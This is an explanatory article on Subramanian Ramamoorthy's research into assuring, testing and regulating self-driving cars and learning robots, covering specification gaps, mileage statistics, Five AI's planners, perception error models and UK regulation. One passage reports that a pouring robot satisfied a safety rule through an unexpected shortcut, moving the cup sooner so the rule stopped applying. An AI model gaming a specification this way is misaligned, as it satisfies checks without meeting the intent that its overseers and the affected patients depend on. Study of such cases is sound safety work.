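# Subramanian Ramamoorthy on assuring and regulating autonomous systems that learn

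## Who is Subramanian Ramamoorthy, and why does he think machine learning strains safety assurance?

Subramanian (Ram) Ramamoorthy is Professor of Robot Learning and Autonomy at the University of Edinburgh, which he joined in 2007 after a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. From 2017 to 2020 he was also vice president for prediction and planning at Five AI, a British start-up developing self-driving cars. He stayed on as its scientific adviser until 2023, by which time Bosch had bought the company. In November 2020 he began leading the governance node, which studied governance and regulation for the UK's £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) research programme. The university's Generative AI Laboratory (GAIL) lists him as its director, and he also directs Edinburgh's Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy.

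An autonomous system consists of a machine that acts with little or no human supervision, its software, and the people around it. Safety assurance means building justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe. Much of Ramamoorthy's work is about how assurance changes when part of the machine has learned its behaviour from data.

Most of his publications on this subject are co-written. His solo texts are mainly slides from talks and doctoral lectures, which state a position in a line or two and leave the argument to be made aloud. Sean Riley interviewed him about self-driving in *Would you Trust a Driverless Car?*, an episode of the TAS programme's podcast. Jessica Fox interviewed him for XpoNorth, a Scottish creative-industries programme, about whether AI will ever be trustworthy, covering topics from self-driving cars to surgery. XpoNorth's notes mention both his Edinburgh chair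 and his Five AI post, so the recording probably dates from around 2020. Both interviews are recordings, with only a few lines of written description.

The extended arguments are in joint papers, mainly two. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design philosophy at Five AI, and Ramamoorthy is the last of its six authors. Chance, Demiris and colleagues (2022) wrote a roadmap for specifying trustworthy autonomous systems, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 and has more than ten authors from across the TAS programme. Some sentences about the Highway Code are nearly identical in the two papers, and Ramamoorthy is the only author they share, so he probably wrote that passage, though neither paper records who drafted what.

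The word "strained" may not be Ramamoorthy's. It comes from unsigned text in the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the governance node, *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020). The announcement quotes him only on the range of technologies the TAS programme covers, from medical diagnostics and Alexa to cars and planes.

### How engineers assure an ordinary machine

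Suppose a train is required not to move with a door open. Engineers derive a specification from this requirement. A specification is a definitive description of what the system must do, so they can build and check the system against it. Here, the specification might be that the controller cuts power to the motors whenever a door sensor reads "open". The engineers design the controller, build it, test it by opening each door in turn, and only then put the train into service. Chance and colleagues observe that existing industry standards follow this order, explicitly or implicitly, from requirements through design, implementation and testing to deployment.

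The engineers then have to convince somebody else that the system is safe. In *Safe Development*, a lecture to doctoral students, Ramamoorthy (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the older one, the developer obeys mandatory rules and safety codes, but many machines are now so complex that heavy-handed rules could forbid the whole intended operation. The alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. He says the standard is "acceptably" safe because absolute safety is impossible in most applications, and the case must state its context because most systems are safe only within some context of use. The argument also has to be clear to a third party such as a regulator. For the train, the top claim would be that it never moves with a door open. Claims about the sensors, the wiring and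 the controller would support it, each with its own tests or proofs. Certification is the formal decision by an authorised body that the product meets its stated requirements.

All this depends on the inference that if the controller meets its specification, and the world behaves as the engineers assumed (the sensor reads "open" when the door is open), then the requirement holds. Chance and colleagues describe computer scientists reasoning in the same way when they define specifications in terms of properties of the environment that they can rely on regardless of what the machine does. Each later test result is meaningful only if both conditions are true.

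Safety arrangements usually rely on a person as well. The University of Edinburgh announcement gives the example of an autopilot, where much of the regulatory framework depends on a pilot who can anticipate all eventualities and take control at any time. People interpret vague instructions sensibly and notice when an assumption has failed. Without them, somebody has to write those judgments into the specification in advance. Keeping a person on standby is a weak solution. In *Interacting with Humans*, Ramamoorthy (2026) teaches what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the ironies of automation: as automation improves, the operator's skill can decay, and it may then fall short in the rare moment when the operator has to step in.

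### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Engineers fit the behaviour of a learning-enabled component to data instead of writing it out, often because nobody can write it out. Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Learning-enabled Robots*, gives the example of cutting soft tissue, for which his group used a grapefruit. One could model the physics of the boundary between peel and pulp, add a cost function and the dynamics of the knife, and solve for the cut as an optimal control problem. The group instead gave the robot a template curve and had it learn corrections. A classifier predicts which material the blade is in from the torque on the tool, and the controller steers along the boundary between the classifier's two outputs. The solution is neat, but it contains no explicit statement of what a correct cut is.

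This is the most basic difficulty for assurance, because the sequence starts from a requirement. Chance and colleagues write that the engineers of some systems cannot state the task at all and have only examples of people doing it well. These examples don't show where acceptable performance ends. In medical imaging, a model may have only a radiologist's high-level label to match, without the reasoning that led to it. The model can then score well against the labels by using irrelevant features of the images. Chance and colleagues mention systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that reached high accuracy this way.

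This kind of problem is called a specification gap, the difference between what people want from a system and what its written requirements or training data capture. In a talk of his own, Ramamoorthy lists "safety and specification gaps" among the fundamental challenges for AI in robots that learn. The same talk describes a partial remedy. A robot learns a pouring movement from demonstrations, and a person then adds a rule: don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl. The demonstrator knows this without having to say it, but the robot has only the movements to learn from. Ramamoorthy and Craig Innes, a colleague at Edinburgh, write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this stays true until that becomes true". They then train the robot with two penalties, one that grows as the movement departs from the demonstration and one that grows as it breaks the rule.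 The second penalty also covers examples that the training procedure searches for because they are likely to break the rule. The method can't enforce rules that nobody thought to state, which are the ones that worry safety engineers.

### Rules for human readers

Driving does have written rules, but they are not yet specifications for a machine. Hawasly and colleagues and Chance and colleagues both show this with Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells a driver who has started to overtake to "move back to the left as soon as you can" but not to "cut in".

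An example with invented numbers, taken from neither paper, shows how much Rule 163 leaves open. A car doing 25 m/s passes one doing 20 m/s, so once it is clear, the gap between them grows by 5 m every second. If not cutting in means leaving the slower driver a two-second gap, the overtaking car must get 40 m ahead, which takes 8 seconds. If a one-second gap is enough, it needs only 20 m, which takes 4 seconds. Rule 163 is consistent with both. On a two-way road, the longer gap means four more seconds on the wrong side. The overtaking car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 100 m in that time, so the driver who is more careful about cutting in needs 200 m more of empty road.

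Human drivers settle this by judgement, and society checks that judgement. Chance and colleagues point out that driving lessons spend much of their time on special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules as everyone else does. An engineer can instead pick a number, and a tester can then confirm that the car always leaves, say, a second and a half. But this only confirms that the car follows the engineer's reading of Rule 163, not that the reading is right.

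In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Ramamoorthy (2025) puts "specifying safety" first in a list of difficulties, ahead of the mismatch between simulation and reality and the rarity of the events that matter. His example is a formal rule for traffic lights: a car may not cross on yellow if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than a set threshold. Safety rules like this can be formalised, but this one can be checked only after somebody makes the disputed judgement of where to set the threshold.

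In his 2026 lecture, Ramamoorthy calls traffic laws "well defined" and says the difficulty lies in the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. The joint papers, however, describe exceptions, conflicts and open-ended guidance in the driving rules themselves. The difference may be only one of emphasis, since the rule for a red light is more definite than "reasonable care". Either way, a developer cannot check whether a car complies just by giving a computer the legal text.

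Perfect compliance with safety rules would not be enough either. Chance and colleagues imagine an automated car in a market square full of people wandering across the road. The safest thing is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take all day. A car that creeps forward makes progress but takes on some risk. The developer has to specify how much risk to allow, and there is no written standard for the social norms involved.

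### Assumptions about everybody else

The train controller needed one modest assumption about its environment, but a car needs much less reliable assumptions about other drivers. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Whether a car follows this rule depends partly on what the other driver does next, and the car cannot see that driver's intentions. Chance and colleagues conclude that a specification needs some limit on what others might do, and that the safety of the whole system is in question if others exceed it.

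Dropping the assumptions does not work either. In another of their examples, a program tries to derive a controller for a warehouse robot from the single requirement that the robot must never hit a wall. The program allows for the worst case, in which walls move and hit the robot, so it reports that no controller can satisfy the requirement. The designer has to add that walls don't move, which a human reader would have taken for granted. That assumption is easy to state and true, but there is no equivalent one for pedestrians.

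Ramamoorthy explains the same trade-off in his 2026 lecture using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a scheme from Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua. A car surrounded by others cannot be absolutely safe, so the scheme instead sets formal rules of reasonable conduct, such as keeping a safe distance. An agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly. If every car followed the rules, there could be driving scenarios in which all the rules were enforceable at once. Ramamoorthy titles his slide on this "AI Utopia" and names two limits, models of other agents and the reliability of the car's own perception. Hawasly and colleagues say the scheme is in line with their thinking but want requirements that can express more.

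The natural response is to study how people behave. In *Developing a platform for AI for assistive autonomy*, Ramamoorthy and Bordallo Micó (2024) argue that safe deployment in cities needs good models of pedestrians and other road users. They describe an instrumented Ford Mondeo for collecting data in Edinburgh, pairing what the car senses with how its driver responds. That should improve the assumptions, but the resulting models will also come from examples of human behaviour, so they will face the same difficulty with unwritten requirements.

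### Machines that keep changing

In the classical sequence, a train does not change between passing its tests and entering service. Most conventional processes assume that engineers can define the requirements completely before operation begins and that the requirements then stay fixed. Chance and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails for systems that adapt in use, such as a drone that learns from experience how to land on a perch in gusty wind. They list six standards and regulations that apply to airborne systems, including DO-178C for aviation software, and say that none covers the kind of machine-learning system now in development for drones.

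Sometimes the user changes too. Their example is a powered mobility device for a disabled child. As the child's movement, perception and confidence develop, the right amount of help changes, so a device that gave the right amount when it was tested may later give too much if it stays the same.

This reason applies to fewer systems than the others do, because a company can train a network and freeze it before shipping, so that it doesn't change in use. A frozen network poses a milder difficulty when it is retrained. Each new version is in effect a new machine, and evidence about the old version carries over only as far as somebody can argue that it does. With frequent software updates, somebody has to make that argument often. Chance and colleagues want certification to continue while the system runs, which raises questions for regulators as much as for engineers.

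### Reliable parts and safe systems

Making the learned parts extremely accurate would not be enough to solve these problems, because reliability is different from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety means that the whole system does not cause harm. A controller that correctly carries out a mistaken specification is perfectly reliable and may kill someone. A lift that keeps breaking down with its doors shut at floor level is unreliable but fairly safe. Hawasly and colleagues say that people in AI sometimes treat safety as a matter of high reliability, for instance of resisting inputs designed to fool a network. They cite Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote *Engineering a Safer World*, against this view.

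In the joint paper, Hawasly and colleagues call reliability "neither the only necessary condition nor a sufficient condition for safety", which allows that it may still be necessary. In his lecture slides, Ramamoorthy makes the stronger claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient.

His main illustration is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When the normal cooling flow stopped, the emergency pumps started, but valves on their pipes had been left shut after earlier maintenance, and a repair tag covered the indicator that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open. The control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the water that was cooling the reactor. The accident is an imperfect example of reliable parts adding up to an unsafe whole, because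 some parts did fail. But several safety devices worked, and the reactor core still partly melted because of how the parts, the displays and the people interacted.

Evidence from driving supports the stronger version of the claim. A 2020 Five AI slide in Ramamoorthy's 2025 lecture puts the collision rate for human drivers at about one per 150,000 miles. At 20 mph, with a decision every two seconds, that is one collision in roughly 13.5 million decisions. The slide places the best machine perception of the time well short of that and lists ways to make up the difference. Some improve perception, such as combining several kinds of sensor. Another is to plan the car's motion to allow for perception errors, which makes the car safer without making the detector more reliable.

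A detector's accuracy figure is of little use until somebody works out which errors matter, since missing a parked car two streets away is harmless but missing one just ahead may not be. Hawasly and colleagues therefore want to study how realistic errors in one component spread through the rest of the vehicle. Chance and colleagues also consider the teams and organisations that design and deploy the system, and state that the vast majority of system failures arise from mistakes made there. They give no figures, so this claim is better read as an experienced opinion.

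### Is the difficulty new?

An engineer who has spent a career on railway signalling or medical devices could fairly object that much of this is familiar. Customers have always made vague requests, and the Three Mile Island accident did not involve machine learning. Chance and colleagues agree that the challenges are not specific to autonomous systems, but say that autonomy makes them worse. Such systems run for a long time among people, meet situations that designers could hardly have anticipated, and keep changing. On a slide, Ramamoorthy asks whether these issues are unique to robotics, answers "NO!", and lists avionics, ships, nuclear reactors and office printers.

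The concession is right for most of the reasons. Leveson's is about engineering in general, and other people's behaviour was a problem for road safety long before computers. "Worse" is a judgement from experience, since Chance and colleagues do not compare defect or accident rates between conventional and autonomous systems.

The exception is the requirement that exists only as examples. A programmer given a vague rule has to interpret it, and the interpretation ends up in the code. If the code for overtaking contains a gap of one and a half seconds, a reviewer can find the number, object to it and have it changed. A network that has learned to overtake from recordings of human drivers also leaves some gap, but there may be no line of code that specifies it. A reviewer who has measured the gap on a dry road behind a small car may have to run another test to find out what it is on a wet road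 behind a lorry.

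## What evidence would show that a self-driving car or a robot is safe enough?

*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest answer of any paper Ramamoorthy co-authored. Five AI published it, and four of the thirteen authors, including Ramamoorthy, worked for or advised the company. The paper doesn't attribute its ideas to individual authors.

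The authors want self-driving cars to reach human levels of safety and then improve on them. In Britain in 2016 there was one motor insurance claim for every 75,000 miles driven, one accident reported to the police for every 2.4 million and one serious injury for every 12.6 million. They guess that the public would want the collision rate to be at most half the human one, and put this at about one incident per 200,000 miles. (Half of one claim per 75,000 miles is one per 150,000, so they must have rounded up or started from a different baseline.)

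### Why not just count miles?

Koopman and colleagues say the obvious test, driving the car a very long way and counting the crashes, is infeasible as the only or main method. They cite a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, on how many miles it would take.

Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that a car beats the human rate, a tester needs a run without deaths so long that a car with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

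m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs along the way, that distance rises to about 435 million miles. This would show only that the car is no worse than average. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, a tester would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the car's death rate equaled that of human drivers. Koopman and colleagues, probably with this kind of calculation in mind, say that road testing would take "billions" of miles for each build of the hardware and software.

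Evidence about less serious crashes takes fewer miles to gather because these crashes are more common. At the British rates above, the same formula gives 38 million miles without a serious injury, or 7 million without an accident reported to the police.

Driverless fleets have since covered distances of this order. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks, and reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence about serious injuries but weak evidence about deaths, because average American drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, and about half the time would cause none. The fleet has driven much further since then. The 2019 judgement still holds for a car that hasn't launched, since no company can drive 275 million test miles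 before carrying its first passenger, but it looks too pessimistic about what a large fleet can show after launch.

The mileage total can't settle how many old miles still count after a software change, so somebody has to argue that from what changed. Most should count if the company has only corrected a map, but few should if it has replaced the network that detects pedestrians. Koopman and colleagues point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, so testing would have to start again with each new build. That seems too strict, as it would make mileage worthless to any company that updates its software every month. A record that pools many versions is good evidence that the company tends to release safe software, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

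The authors are more critical of "miles per disengagement", the average distance a car drives between takeovers by its safety driver. California requires companies to report this number, and a company that competes on it has a reason to discourage its drivers from stepping in.

### Secret exam questions

Koopman and colleagues still want test cars on the road, mainly to discover requirements. A car may encounter a vandalised sign or a place where its sensors fail. Each discovery leads to a new requirement, a new test case or a correction to the simulator.

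Most of the checking would then happen in simulation. Engineers replay a recorded scenario and vary the speeds, positions and noise until the software fails, a method called fuzzing. Other programs generate new scenarios or search a "digital twin", a detailed model of a real district. Under this proposal, testers would choose cases by risk as well as frequency, because rare situations that could kill someone would otherwise hardly appear in the tests.

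A computer that marks these tests needs a definition of good driving. The paper proposes a Digital Highway Code, a public, machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions that also covers exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction. This has the same problem as Rule 163 on overtaking, and the paper lists how to express such a code formally among its open research questions. It also argues that existing formal rules can be too cautious. It estimates that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would hold a car to 10 to 15 mph near a child playing by parked cars, where people "can and do drive safely" at 20 to 25 mph.

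Each certificate would apply to one version of this code and one operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the car to work. The authors say that the requirements for a domain must be a complete specification, but also that a gap between the requirements and the real world will always remain. These claims can't both be true, so a regulator would have to decide when enough of the requirements had been discovered, and the paper gives no rule for deciding this.

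The most original proposal is a way for companies to share dangerous scenarios. These are expensive to find and give a company an advantage over its rivals, so it has little reason to give them away. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers submit scenarios to a UK certification authority and choose whether to make them public. Independent test houses would run every candidate car through the whole catalogue. A developer whose car failed a private scenario would learn only roughly what went wrong, for instance that the car failed with a cyclist. It would have to improve the car's handling of cyclists in general, because it couldn't tune the software to a test it hadn't seen. Companies could also license their private scenarios to developers preparing for certification.

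This gives each developer a reason to submit tests that its own car passes and its rivals' cars may fail. But the authors suggest the authority might accept a scenario once cars from more than one developer had passed it. That rule would exclude the scenarios that every car fails, which a regulator most needs to know about.

The paper ends with questions for policymakers:

- Could a scheme that rewards sharing improve safety across the industry and set a high UK standard?
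- Can companies agree on one language for describing scenarios?
- What should the simulator have to do, and would the government invite bids to build it?
- Could the authority publish the mechanism that decides whether a car has passed?
- Is an existing quality standard for car suppliers enough to check that later cars match the approved one?

Five AI had a commercial interest in some of the answers, since the authors also want the government to help create a market for simulation tools.

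### A safety case for seven miles of London

*StreetWise* (2019), a public summary of the safety case for Five AI's trials in Croydon and Bromley, shows what a real argument for road trials contained. TRL, a transport research company, wrote it with Five AI's support.

The aim of the safety case is to reduce the trial's risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British safety law. It covers only modified Ford Mondeo hybrids on one route, about seven miles each way, with speed limits of 30 mph or less. It lists hazards, including passengers getting in and out, unsafe acts by other road users and a distracted safety driver. According to the case, each hazard has a mitigation. The supporting evidence includes police collision records for the route, simulated replays of earlier drives for each software update, track tests at Millbrook Proving Ground and road tests without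 passengers. TRL and the insurer Direct Line had to approve changes to the driving system before it went on public roads.

TRL calls the safety driver "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated operation. The safety case therefore supports a claim about a car with a trained person ready to take over and an engineer monitoring the system from the next seat, but it provides very little evidence about the same car with nobody at the wheel. The public version also contains no test results or failure rates, so readers can't check its argument.

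### Building safety into the planner

Tests come after the car is designed, but Hawasly and colleagues prefer to put safety requirements into the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, from the start. Under their planner's hard constraints, every path must avoid collisions, stay on the road, and include only movements the car can physically make. Soft constraints describe preferences, such as steady progress and gentle braking. The planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties for the soft constraints, J = Σ ωᵢθᵢ, but only over paths that satisfy all the hard ones. If collisions were only a penalty in that sum, enough extra progress could outweigh a collision.

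This problem is difficult to solve quickly because the equations are nonlinear, and a solver may find no path or return a poor one close to its starting guess. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020), with Ramamoorthy as last author, therefore solves it in two stages. The first stage treats the car as a point with simplified motion and finds a rough path. The second uses that path as its starting guess to solve the full problem for the next eight seconds of driving.

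In 4,000 simulated overtaking problems, the two-stage planner found a path 98.32% of the time, compared with 87.79% for a baseline that started from its own previous plan. The two-stage planner took longer, averaging 0.92 seconds per plan against 0.56. It also left about 67 problems unsolved, and a real car would need a fallback for such cases, such as emergency braking. The first stage's benefit appears smaller against a different baseline. In a separate set of 4,000 problems, Eiras and colleagues found that the second stage solved 97.76% when it started from the first stage's rough path and 95.95% when it started from all zeros.

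A solution to the planning problem is safe only if the planner's information about the world is correct. In these tests, the simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything around it. The planner predicted that other vehicles would hold their speed and follow their lanes, so the "hard" constraint against collisions is only as reliable as that prediction.

The two-stage planner takes nearly a second per plan, which is too slow for fast traffic. In *PILOT* (2020), Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, again with Ramamoorthy as last author, trained a neural network to imitate it. The network proposes a path almost at once, and the second-stage solver then corrects it. On simulated problems from a town outside the training data, the average planning time fell from 0.87 seconds to 0.12, with almost no loss in plan quality. The solver reached a valid plan in 96.8% of cases, compared with 99.2%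 for the original planner.

Pulver and colleagues describe the correction in their abstract as "guaranteeing fulfilment of safety and comfort requirements". In 2022 Hawasly and colleagues wrote, more accurately, that the combination "would not guarantee the satisfaction of all the specification at all times", because the solver may not finish in the time available. PILOT still gives better evidence than a network on its own, which broke the constraints more often in the same tests. When the solver succeeds, an engineer knows that the plan satisfies every constraint on the list, and when it fails, the software can detect the failure and switch to a fallback.

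### Simulating a car that sees badly

A planner that works with perfect information may cause a crash when it depends on a real detector. Testing the two together takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to reproduce what each sensor would receive and then run a large neural network on the result. A perception error model is a statistical model that replaces the sensing software and reproduces its mistakes with little computation.

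In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues built a model at Five AI that predicts a detector's errors. For each nearby object, the model uses facts such as the object's position and how much of it is hidden to estimate the chance that the detector would miss it and, if the detector finds it, how far off the detected position would be. Ramamoorthy is not an author of this paper, but he co-wrote the 2022 paper that presents the model as part of the company's approach.

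In one simulated test, a car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a parked car. With the real detector, the following car braked as hard as it could 13.5 seconds into the run. With a model of the detector's errors, it did the same at the same moment, and the simulation took about a twentieth of the computing time. With perfect information, it detected the parked car early and used less than a tenth of its braking power, so a simulation without perception errors would not have shown the emergency.

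Sadeghi and colleagues then ran a much larger set of town and motorway drives:

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 seconds | 63 seconds | 471 seconds |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The cars crashed so often partly because a basic planner from the simulator was driving them. The error model reproduces the number of collisions more closely than their timing. It also can't reproduce false positives, where the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there. The real detector sometimes did this with street furniture, which disrupted the planner, so the cars using that detector completed less of their routes.

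The "real" detector also took simulated laser scans as its input. The experiment therefore shows that a simulation needing little compute roughly agrees with one needing much more, and a developer would still have to show that the more demanding simulation matches what happens on the road. Hawasly and colleagues say their methods worked well enough to support field trials in London, but they give no figures from those trials.

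### Robots without millions of miles

Surgical robots have no equivalent of a fleet driving millions of miles. By the same formula, showing that a robot fails in fewer than one operation in a thousand would take about 3,000 operations in a row without a failure, all with the same software.

In his November 2021 talk, Ramamoorthy sets out five levels of autonomy in the operating theatre. Level 1 is assistance from basic control systems. Level 2 covers instrumented tools that a surgeon still largely controls remotely, which he calls the status quo for robot surgery. He puts question marks under levels 3 and 4, conditional and high autonomy, and writes "Undesirable, perhaps" under level 5, full autonomy. His project aims at levels 3 and 4. The robot's specifications would come partly from data and partly from codes of practice, and software would then produce a controller with guarantees that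 it meets them. He also describes "skill prostheses", which might help a moderately skilled person do expert work. A skill prosthesis keeps a surgeon involved, so the safety argument has to cover the surgeon as well as the robot.

The rule about not tipping a cup until it is near the bowl is a small example of such a specification. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested it on a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, with a cup full of rubber ducks. Human operators tended to tip the cup too early. Adding the rule cut the penalty for breaking it from 0.0833 to 0.0038, while the penalty for departing from the demonstration rose from 0.0033 to 0.0293. A penalty of zero would guarantee that the movement satisfied the rule; 0.0038 is close to zero but does not guarantee it. Innes and Ramamoorthy do not report how many ducks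 the robot spilled.

The robot also met the rule in an unexpected way. It delayed the final tip, as one might expect, but it also moved the cup to the container sooner, so the rule stopped applying earlier. Such a shortcut is harmless with ducks, but an engineer would want to know about every one before a robot used a scalpel on a patient.

Innes and Ramamoorthy also used simulated two-dimensional movements to test whether robots could learn rules that hold in new situations. On 20 unseen cases, training with a rule to stay within bounds cut the average penalty from 0.0286 to 0.0022. Searching during training for inputs likely to break the rule cut it further, to 0.0002. The search helped much less with a rule about avoiding an obstacle, where it lowered the penalty from 0.0272 to 0.0192. These results are good evidence that the method works, but a safety case for surgery would need much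 more.

### What Britain now asks for

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". Ministers must write a Statement of Safety Principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

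The statement was still a draft in September 2026. ITS UK, a transport industry body that supports it, writes in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) that the draft covers compliance with traffic rules, response to hazards, predictable behaviour, operation within defined limits and protection of vulnerable road users. The principles will also guide monitoring after authorisation.

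The Act partly resembles the 2019 paper. Its authorisations specify locations and circumstances, much as Koopman and colleagues wanted a certificate for each operational design domain, and both the Act and the paper compare the car with human drivers. The Act doesn't include the paper's more unusual ideas, a machine-readable Highway Code and a catalogue of secret scenarios. The similarities don't show that the paper influenced the Act, because the Act grew out of a Law Commissions review that began in 2018 and many engineers already held similar views.

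Ingham (2026), in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, reported in August that Transport for London had licensed Uber vehicles with driving software from the British company Wayve as private hire cars. The supervised service had launched by early September, according to Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*. As in Croydon, evidence from supervised trips covers the car and its supervisor together. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discussed criteria for local consent to driverless services that went beyond safety to include congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services.

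The Act's standard also increases the mileage needed to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes drivers who were drunk, tired or speeding, so a careful and competent driver must have a lower rate. There is no official figure for such a driver, but if the rate were half the average, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death would double to about 550 million miles.

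## Does a regulator need to understand how the machine decides?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system reaches its outputs. Five AI wanted the software that predicts what other vehicles will do to be interpretable. Hawasly, Ramamoorthy and four colleagues write that interpretability is "a necessary requirement and a stepping stone" towards a less opaque system, though it is not sufficient for safe prediction. Their claim covers prediction software, not the whole car.

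They give no argument for the word "necessary", and taken literally it is too strong, because a network could predict other drivers perfectly even if nobody understood it. A more defensible claim is that if nobody can follow the predictions, a developer will struggle to show that they are safe before the car has a long record on the road. Hawasly and colleagues want designers and testers to be able to find faults in the software and check it against stated properties. They also want the car to explain its actions to its users.

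### Why has that car stopped?

Five AI's main attempt at this was IGP2. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of it in simulation. Ramamoorthy is the last of the paper's seven authors. IGP2 assumes that other drivers are roughly rational, meaning they have a destination and take a sensible path to it.

The software first uses the map to list places where another car might be going, such as each exit from a junction. For each of these goals it works out two plans. One is the best the car could have done from the point where IGP2 first observed it. The other starts with what the car has actually done and continues as well as possible from there. IGP2 scores both plans on things like driving time, smoothness and distance from the vehicle in front. If the ideal plan scores r̂ and the actual one r̄, the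 likelihood of the observed driving, given that goal, is:

L = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

β is a scaling constant, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1. A car that has driven ideally for a goal gets a likelihood of 1, and the likelihood falls towards 0 as its driving makes less sense for that goal. IGP2 then multiplies each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

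In one test, the automated car is waiting to enter a road at a junction. A second car approaches from the east, slows down and stops, while a third approaches from the west. Stopping makes sense if the second car is turning right across the third car's path, but wastes time if it is turning left or going straight on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping loses 0.2 points if the goal is a right turn and 3 points if it is either alternative. The likelihood of the stop is then 0.82 for a right turn and 0.05 for each alternative. If the three goals were equally likely at first, the probability of a right turn rises from 33% to 0.82 / 0.92, or 89%. The second car will probably wait for the third, so the automated car can go.

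A tree search makes that last decision. Once a second it runs 30 simulations of the traffic. In each one it picks a goal and a path for every other car at random, weighted by the probabilities, then tries a sequence of up to five actions for the automated car, such as changing lane or taking an exit. Collisions score badly, and the software chooses the opening action that led to the best results.

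Across 100 variations of the junction test, the car took 7.2 seconds on average. It took 9.8 seconds when it assumed that other cars would keep a constant speed, and 12.9 when it always waited for oncoming traffic on priority lanes to pass. In a lane-changing test, the car took about 6 seconds with all the methods.

The method's attraction is that an engineer can explain the early start at the junction in a sentence. But Albrecht and colleagues wrote the explanations for their tests themselves, and they report no study of whether anyone else found them useful. The simulated drivers also chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 expects, so their intentions were probably easier to recognise than those of real drivers.

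The same experiments show why interpretability is not enough. One variant of IGP2 planned only for each car's most probable goal and path. When another car slowed down and then unexpectedly accelerated, it hit the automated car in 2–3% of runs. The full version had no collisions. An engineer could understand both versions equally well, but the full version was safer because it allowed for less probable goals.

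*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, including Ramamoorthy, 2021) extended the method to vehicles that the automated car can't see. When another car's behaviour makes sense only if something is hidden behind a building, the software raises its estimate of the probability that something is there. In simulations with a hidden vehicle, this estimate always rose as the software observed more of the other car's driving. Hawasly and colleagues report that the method reduced collisions. They also describe a prototype, built on IGP2, that answers people's questions about the car's decisions in ordinary language.

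### Proving things about a prediction

An engineer can follow IGP2's reasoning, but the method is too slow to run in real time and too complex to verify formally. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) replaces IGP2's planning with decision trees learned from recordings of real traffic. Ramamoorthy did not co-write *GRIT*, but he co-wrote the Five AI overview that presents it as part of the company's approach.

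A decision tree is a series of simple questions. For a car that might go straight on at a junction, one question is whether it is in the correct lane, and another is whether it is angled more than 0.05 radians to the left. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each answer multiplies it by a weight. In one tree, being in the correct lane multiplies it by 1.97 and being angled to the left multiplies it by 0.30, which leaves 0.291 (the published weights are rounded). It is easy to see that the figure is low because the car seems to be turning out of the correct lane.

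Engineers can also translate the tree into logical statements and give them to a program called a solver. To check a property, they have the solver search for a combination of inputs that would break it. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible input, including untested ones. A check took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree.

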